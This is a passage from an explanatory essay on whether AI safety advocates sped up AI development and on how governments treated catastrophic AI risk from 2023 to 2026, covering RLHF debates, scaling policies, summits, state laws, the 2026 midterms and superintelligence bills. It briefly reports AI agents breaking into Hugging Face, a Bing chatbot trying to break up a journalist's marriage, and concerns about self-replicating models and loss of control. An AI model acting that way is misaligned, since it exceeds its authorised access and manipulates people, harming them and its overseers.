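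Tallinn's investment could also signal his approval of Anthropic. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in the company, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans. Tallinn thinks his own investment may have helped Anthropic recruit at first, though he isn't sure. If it did, the fact that others could have replaced his money is only part of the answer, because a venture capitalist could not have reassured worried engineers in the same way.

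### Whether careful companies change the others

Defenders of Anthropic also argue that somebody careful has to be at the frontier. If people who worry about catastrophe refuse to work on advanced AI, they say, the refusal slows the field only a little and leaves it to people who aren't worried. A company at the frontier can also set an example, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top", by adopting safeguards that put pressure on its rivals to do the same.

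There is some evidence that Anthropic's example influenced its rivals. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar ones. But the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them. Anthropic, known for its caution, also gave its rivals less reason to keep their pledges to pause when it dropped its own in February 2026.

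The argument that safety research needs advanced models is stronger. METR could not have studied how OpenAI's agents cooperated in July 2026 if nobody had built agents that could cooperate. That justifies having some frontier models to study, but it doesn't show that the movement's friends had to build them, or that they had to do it so early. Researchers could have studied Google's models a few years later, if Google had let them.

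### When safety made the product better

The method of training chatbots on people's ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others developed it at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, first on video games and simulated robots. They meant it as a step towards supervising more capable systems. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

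Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thinks it let researchers move on to harder problems and had only a small effect on AI progress. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought training on human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also become much more capable, and that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

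Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI. He was also worried about the number of companies that ChatGPT had drawn into the race.

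These estimates are for the whole release, so the part due to human feedback is smaller. Two versions of an OpenAI model from 2022 can be roughly compared to isolate that part, because only the later one was trained with this kind of reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two, and accuracy on ordinary test questions is a poor guide to whether a company is willing to release a chatbot to the public.

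Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to break up a journalist's marriage, was better evidence. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he considered the result commercially unviable. But his belief about the training relied on another forum member's guess.

Another commenter questioned the defence that someone would have invented the method anyway, because the safety benefits would then have come anyway too, making the work neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that most science has its effect this way. He is right, but the commercial benefits also came sooner. Christiano thinks the more serious charge against the safety movement is that its members helped to train large language models at all, which is what the critics say about Anthropic's founders.

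### Inviting governments to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known appeal to national security. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the government would end up running its own AI project. He took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to deal with it.

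The argument that an American lead over China would provide time for safety can defeat itself. China has its own reasons to fear an American lead, and if it responds by speeding up, both the lead and the time for safety shrink. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly. They wanted to reach advanced AI before Google and ended up with a race among several companies.

It is harder to show that safety advocates caused governments to race. Landau-Taylor predicted that a government would race once it believed the warnings. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive dismiss the warnings but still want America to stay ahead. Both men value AI for its economic and military power, which they could have learned about from any successful product. Landau-Taylor's forecast that safety-minded researchers would go to work for the military has been more accurate. In 2025 Anthropic launched models for American national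 security agencies and, like OpenAI, won a defence contract worth up to $200 million.

### A climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) offer a more general reason to think that safety work could backfire. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would still fall, but from higher up, and would die instead of breaking a few bones.

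Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. One possible definition of a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
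4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't provide safety measures. It doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't grow more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

An optimist would deny that failure is certain. The reply is that safeguards depend on fallible people, and that getting close to perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, which destruction does not. On this view, even if AI improves defence as fast as attack, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a single period when attack is ahead is enough for a catastrophe.

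Suppose, though, that safeguards can lower the chance of failure. Say failure is certain without them and does 1 unit of damage, but with them has probability p and does k units. The safeguards are worth having if p × k is less than 1. If they let AI grow until a failure is ten times as bad, they must cut the chance of failure below 10%, or below 50% if it is only twice as bad. The first premise sets p at 1, so safeguards do more harm than good whenever k is above 1. The argument depends mostly on that premise, which the paper supports with general considerations rather than an estimate of how reliable safeguards can be.

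The comparison with climbing also depends on the first fall ending the climb, but a small AI disaster would not necessarily end AI development. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, then resumed. If companies carry on after a small disaster, refusing safeguards allows that disaster without preventing the larger one that follows. Cappelen and his colleagues reply that safety may bring catastrophe sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so develops faster. This repeats the complaint about human feedback. It applies to safety measures that make a product easier to sell, but much less to an outside audit or a limit on what an agent can reach.

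The paper suggests that the argument might support banning some AI research or restricting hardware, as well as moving away from some safety work. Someone who accepted the whole argument would have no reason to leave AI companies unregulated.

### Months lost against risk reduced

Suppose the movement brought dangerous AI forward by m months, and that each lost month raised the chance of catastrophe by v percentage points. Suppose also that its research, tests and influence on companies lowered that chance by r points. The net benefit in percentage points is then

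r − m × v

Nobody has measured any of the three quantities, so these numbers are illustrative. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and two more years with very capable models would halve it, each of those months lowers the risk by about 0.21 percentage points. A month when models were weak, and the few people working on safety had little to study, might lower it by a twentieth as much, or 0.01 points. This example sets r at 1 point.

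| Months of acceleration | Net benefit if the lost months were early ones | Net benefit if they were late ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.99 | +0.79 |
| 12 | +0.88 | −1.50 |
| 24 | +0.75 | −4.00 |

If the lost months were early ones, the movement did more good than harm in every row. If they were late ones, it did more harm than good once the acceleration passed about five months. With 12 months of acceleration and any r between about 0.13 and 2.5 points, whether the movement did more good or more harm depends on the value of a lost month.

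So it matters how the acceleration happened. If the movement only brought GPT-3 forward by a year, researchers lost a year with weaker models but will have just as long with the powerful ones. Christiano makes a similar point when he says that little work to reduce risk was happening each week in 2018. But if the movement permanently increased investment and the number of competitors, it also shortened the final period before dangerous AI, when an extra month would be most useful. The founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic probably did some of both. Either way, there is less time to pass laws and build institutions, which depends more on calendar years than on access to advanced models.

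Landau-Taylor would argue that v has the wrong sign. If institutions are decaying and delay makes things worse, each month by which the movement sped up AI development was an unintended benefit.

### What could settle it

Some useful evidence probably exists in private files. The terms that other investors offered DeepMind in 2010 and Anthropic in 2021 would show how replaceable the movement's money was. Google's internal plans from 2020 to 2022 would show how soon it meant to build something like ChatGPT. OpenAI could also train one base model with and without human feedback and let ordinary users choose between the results. That would measure the commercial value of human feedback far better than the two models of 2022 do.

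Companies have little reason to publish records that would show whether the warnings sped up the race, and the best records so far became public only because of a dispute between two billionaires. The people who could testify have reputations and shares at stake. Founders accused of starting a race will tend to say it was inevitable, while critics of the movement have reason to exaggerate its importance.

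Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026, but the court did not examine whether founding OpenAI had made the world safer. The judge had made clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. On 18 May, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late.

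## What governments did with the argument

Between 2023 and 2026, the idea that AI is a catastrophic risk entered official policy and then fell out of favour with most Western governments. It came back within the same period, partly for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

### The order, the summit and the institutes

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that imposed the first American duty aimed at frontier models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

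The order set no standard for models to meet and gave officials no power to stop a release. No model was yet publicly known to have been trained with 10²⁶ operations. But the threshold outlasted the order, because California's legislators put it into both SB 1047 and SB 53.

Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, citing both deliberate misuse and problems of control. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but took on no legal duties. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable.

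In November 2023, Britain turned its taskforce on advanced models into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States launched its own institute. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for similar institutes, and in autumn 2024 the American government formed an international network of them. The British and American institutes tested models by agreement with the developers, who could have refused.

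In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht gave safety advocates much of the credit for these successes. By his account, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met repeatedly with prominent advocates, and those meetings led to the institute and the summit. Leicht thinks the advocates succeeded because politicians in 2023 knew how little they understood about AI and wanted someone to explain it, and the experts who did so could add their own warnings.

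ChatGPT, which had made every government curious about AI a few months earlier, probably explains when governments started to worry about catastrophe, but the advocates probably explain much of what they worried about. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces how the G7 group of rich democracies wrote about AI over a decade. Before ChatGPT, its leaders and ministers mentioned bias, privacy and accountability. In late 2023 they issued a voluntary code of conduct asking developers to test for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. A chatbot used to write poems and homework is unlikely to have given ministers the idea of self-replication.

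### How "safety" fell out of favour

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Congress had never made the reporting duty law, so revoking the order was enough to end it.

Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the third summit in the series, in Paris. France had called it the AI Action Summit and filled it with announcements of investment. According to Kraus, Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which discussed AI ethics. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

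The institutes changed their names next. Within days of the Paris meeting, Britain's became the AI Security Institute. It announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although the government had said in 2023 that it would study bias and misinformation. It kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks. Although the institute dropped "safety" from its name, the work that Kraus shows Britain giving up concerned present harm rather than catastrophe. Lazar and Nelson had feared that the two subjects would be separated in this way.

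The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that summer, with the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects the new Congress to ask what testing the centre still does, and whether changes in its staff and leadership have reduced its capacity or independence. The answers will be more informative than the name, because an institute can lose its ability to find dangers without anyone formally ending that work.

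Part of the hostility arose because the word "safety" was ambiguous. Biden's policies had covered discrimination and misinformation as well as weapons, and some Republicans came to regard "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". The dispute also hurt people who worried only about dangers such as engineered viruses.

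France had changed its position before Trump's election, so the election can't explain the whole retreat. In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it was working with Germany and Italy to keep binding rules for them out of the act. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs and a founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the act "could kill Mistral". Governments see more to lose from strict rules on AI developers once their country has a promising AI company.

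Other governments also became more reluctant to regulate AI in 2025. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in applying the AI Act, and Britain kept postponing its own bill. Kraus found that the G7's statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety".

Governments changed their statements and plans more than they changed existing law. The 2023 achievements that rested on an executive order or on goodwill disappeared fastest, while the statute Europe passed in 2024 stayed in force.

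### What legislators did in the meantime

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz championed the moratorium in the Senate, where a later version tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The vote count exaggerates how many senators opposed a moratorium. A compromise had collapsed the evening before, and even Cruz then voted for removal. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had negotiated the compromise, abandoned it because she wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors objected to losing their powers. People worried about catastrophe also opposed the moratorium, but they could not have defeated it alone.

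Trump tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, with an order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Later that month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, shorter than California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a law that provides for audits of frontier developers, which California had left out of SB 53.

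Europe has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2025 the AI Act has placed duties on all developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, must also test them for severe risks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission could not punish violations for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order developers to withdraw them from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Trump administration has lobbied against the act, so the effect of these powers will depend on whether the Commission is willing to use them against American companies.

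In Washington, the warnings of September 2026 led to a voluntary accord rather than a law. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it. Anthropic had revised its scaling policy seven months earlier, which showed how easily a company can change a voluntary commitment. The accord is more interesting as a sign of political pressure, since Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax that same month.

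### What the voters were angry about

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI was a prominent subject in the campaign, mostly because of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models.

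In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called an issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, but two reports describe the issue differently. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, says the question was about data centres. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives the same 56% total for "AI and data centers" together. If the question combined the two, we can't tell from the poll which one voters had in mind.

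Answers to other questions also make the 56% less impressive. In a separate exit poll by CBS, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Trump's approval stood at 38%. The CBS figures make very doubtful an investment analyst's comment to Reuters, cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

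The best evidence on motives comes from a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026, which its researchers described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They found that 65% opposed a data centre in their own community, including 52% of Republicans. They then asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
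|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as heavy use of water | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the 13% gave a reason that is about AI itself, and even that group is mixed. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale, but somebody who distrusts AI because it may take her job would be counted with them. The share who were thinking of loss of control must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Brendan Steinhauser told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and paying more for energy. He didn't mention catastrophe in that explanation, though he had good reason to as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group.

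The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is only an association, and people who had already decided to vote against Trump's party may have come to oppose data centres afterwards.

Local ballot measures gave voters a more direct say on data centres. The published counts differ by less than they seem to. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports 41 measures in ten states on 3 November, with 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. Engadget used another tracker, which listed 45 measures. On the morning after the vote, 33 had passed, six were on course to pass, one had gone against the campaigners for limits and five places had reported nothing. If the 11 undecided measures all passed, the total would be 44, the number in FOX 2 Detroit's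 *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders has used a third figure, 46 communities out of 47. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports the same count from the reference site Ballotpedia for the whole of 2026. The single exception in every count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for extra review of large industrial projects.

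These were local measures, and many were modest. Engadget describes bans in two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, though The Conversation's article mentions an "outright ban" in Ohio. The most common approach was a limit on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Other measures paused construction for 180 days or gave residents a say over large projects. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a building that trains frontier models and one that stores photographs. A company that faces such a limit in Ohio can also build elsewhere, so the votes may raise its costs without changing what it does with its models.

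Most voters in the CBS poll did think AI does more harm than good, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that these voters opposed data centres in their communities. A politician can fairly claim that the public wants more rules for AI companies. Sanders goes further when he cites the 46 local votes in a speech that also warns of human extinction, because most people who cast those votes probably had more immediate worries.

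### The new Congress and the veto

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September in response to the extinction risk. The bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also halt work on the most advanced models below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

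The bill goes well beyond the licensing scheme Altman proposed in 2023. It is also stricter than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which set conditions for lifting the prohibition. The definition of superintelligence would be the hardest part to apply, because computers have long exceeded people at particular tasks. Officials would have to decide how many abilities, and which ones, make a system superintelligent. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill anyway. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

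Other Democrats want something narrower. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of advanced models. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Amodei and Narayanan, who agree on little else, both want the law to address this use of AI. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

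Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado thinks Congress first needs a better way to work on AI, so he proposed a select committee. A Democratic-led working group on AI had met technology executives three years earlier, but he complained of a perception that "we haven't done anything". He withheld his endorsement in the contest for Senate Democratic leader while he pressed both candidates for a plan. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, supported the committee, WFTV reported, but he lost to Chuck Schumer by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he supported it. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel because it would take work away from them.

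Cruz also thought it made "no sense" to take AI away from the existing committees, but he hoped to see the two parties "finding common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Nineteen months earlier he had accused a non-profit of smuggling censorship into safety standards. That accusation is compatible with his hope for common ground, because "catastrophic risk" leaves out bias and misinformation, the parts of AI safety that he disliked. He has not said which duties he would accept.

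Trump can veto any bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted and every Democrat wanted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. They would need four Republican senators just to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Sanders is hopeful about Trump. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) quotes him telling NPR that the president "is not stupid" and "changes his mind every day". In remarks reported by WPXI's *The Latest*, Trump said on 1 December that he wanted to make deals with the Democrats on health care and other subjects, but he did not mention AI.

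The old Congress has made more progress on electricity. In September the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito and others introduced a bill that would change the permitting process for energy projects and protect households from the cost of powering data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

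| Proposal | Main concern | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Energy supply and electricity bills | The Senate has voted to advance it and must still consider amendments |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is rewriting it | Catastrophic risk, including AI that builds AI | No Republican support for the changes yet |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Extinction and loss of control | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
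| Select committee on AI | All of these | No decision |

The 73 votes were for a procedural step, but they exceed the two-thirds of the Senate needed to override a veto. So far, Congress has come closer to a veto-proof majority on electricity prices than on any other AI problem.

### Quiet advice or a public campaign

People who want laws on catastrophic risk disagree about how to use this opening. They differ on whether to persuade officials privately or campaign in public, and on whether to ask only for rules on catastrophe or join forces with people who care about jobs, children and data centres.

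Leicht argued in 2025 that the private approach had stopped working. Politicians now thought they understood AI, and officials who had once wanted neutral briefings could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. The advocates had nothing else to offer. Most people told pollsters that they favoured safety rules, but hardly anyone ranked the subject among their priorities. Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats closely enough to attack it, and Democrats did not care enough to defend it. The two parties sometimes make low-profile deals on technical subjects, but these tend to be cheap, and many safety proposals are not.

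He warned advocates against two shortcuts. The first was to rename the same proposals "AI security", because officials would notice that the same people were asking for the same things. He thought advocates should first decide which demands they were willing to give up. The second was to take quick victories by supporting broad state bills or joining environmentalists against data centres. Such allies would bring their own unpopular demands, and when one of these went wrong, opponents could blame the safety movement. He also doubted that a state law could affect the outcome much.

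Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (internet slang for ordinary people), published in spring 2026, makes the opposite case. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men with signs that an outsider would barely understand. A movement of that size can't put pressure on anyone. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the groups that turn up will shape the result. He thinks people will march over jobs, surveillance and their children, and that all these concerns stem from the power of a few unaccountable executives.

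Leicht replies in the same article that a movement about everything would end up dropping existential risk. He thinks the advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague approval of regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could ruin both. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. That result could support Leicht's view that allies would drop the subject as soon as they had to compromise, or McCoy's view that it has no chance without allies. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and whose own main fear is extinction, sides with McCoy and compares the movement to islands that need an ocean to connect them.

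A public campaign about extinction also risks inspiring violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk and posted in a public chat group run by the campaign PauseAI, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, over a recording in which he called burning down the laboratories a "proper reaction". He said he regretted the words. Transformer points out that decades of climate campaigning have not led to comparable violence against oil executives, and suggests that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. That is plausible, but one comparison can't establish it, and few climate campaigners say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years.

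Events have since gone against some of Leicht's expectations. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but Schumer's office now promises "comprehensive legislation" on AI's "serious risks". He thought a warning short of disaster might never come, but OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face. State laws also proved more useful than he had predicted, since Trahan can treat them as a minimum for the federal law. His general account has held up better than these forecasts. He had written that a cause in a party's platform gets taken up when majorities change, and that is roughly what has happened. The campaign against Alex Bores also showed that people who write state AI laws do attract well-funded enemies.

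The two approaches are also less separate than the argument suggests. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders at their institute in Berkeley, and seven months later he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The sequence doesn't prove that they persuaded him, but as in Leicht's story about Sunak, a few experts talked to one politician, in this case one who draws large crowds.

A broad coalition seems better at getting AI onto the agenda, as the moratorium's defeat and the midterms suggest, but it helps less with the wording of a law. A voter who wants lower electricity bills won't notice if the final text omits audits of AI that builds AI, so someone negotiating the law has to care about that clause. A narrow bill also has better odds in the Senate for the next two years. Cruz has said the parties might agree on catastrophic risk, and if Democrats add rules on jobs or bias to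 please their own voters, they could find it harder to win the four Republicans they need, let alone eleven.
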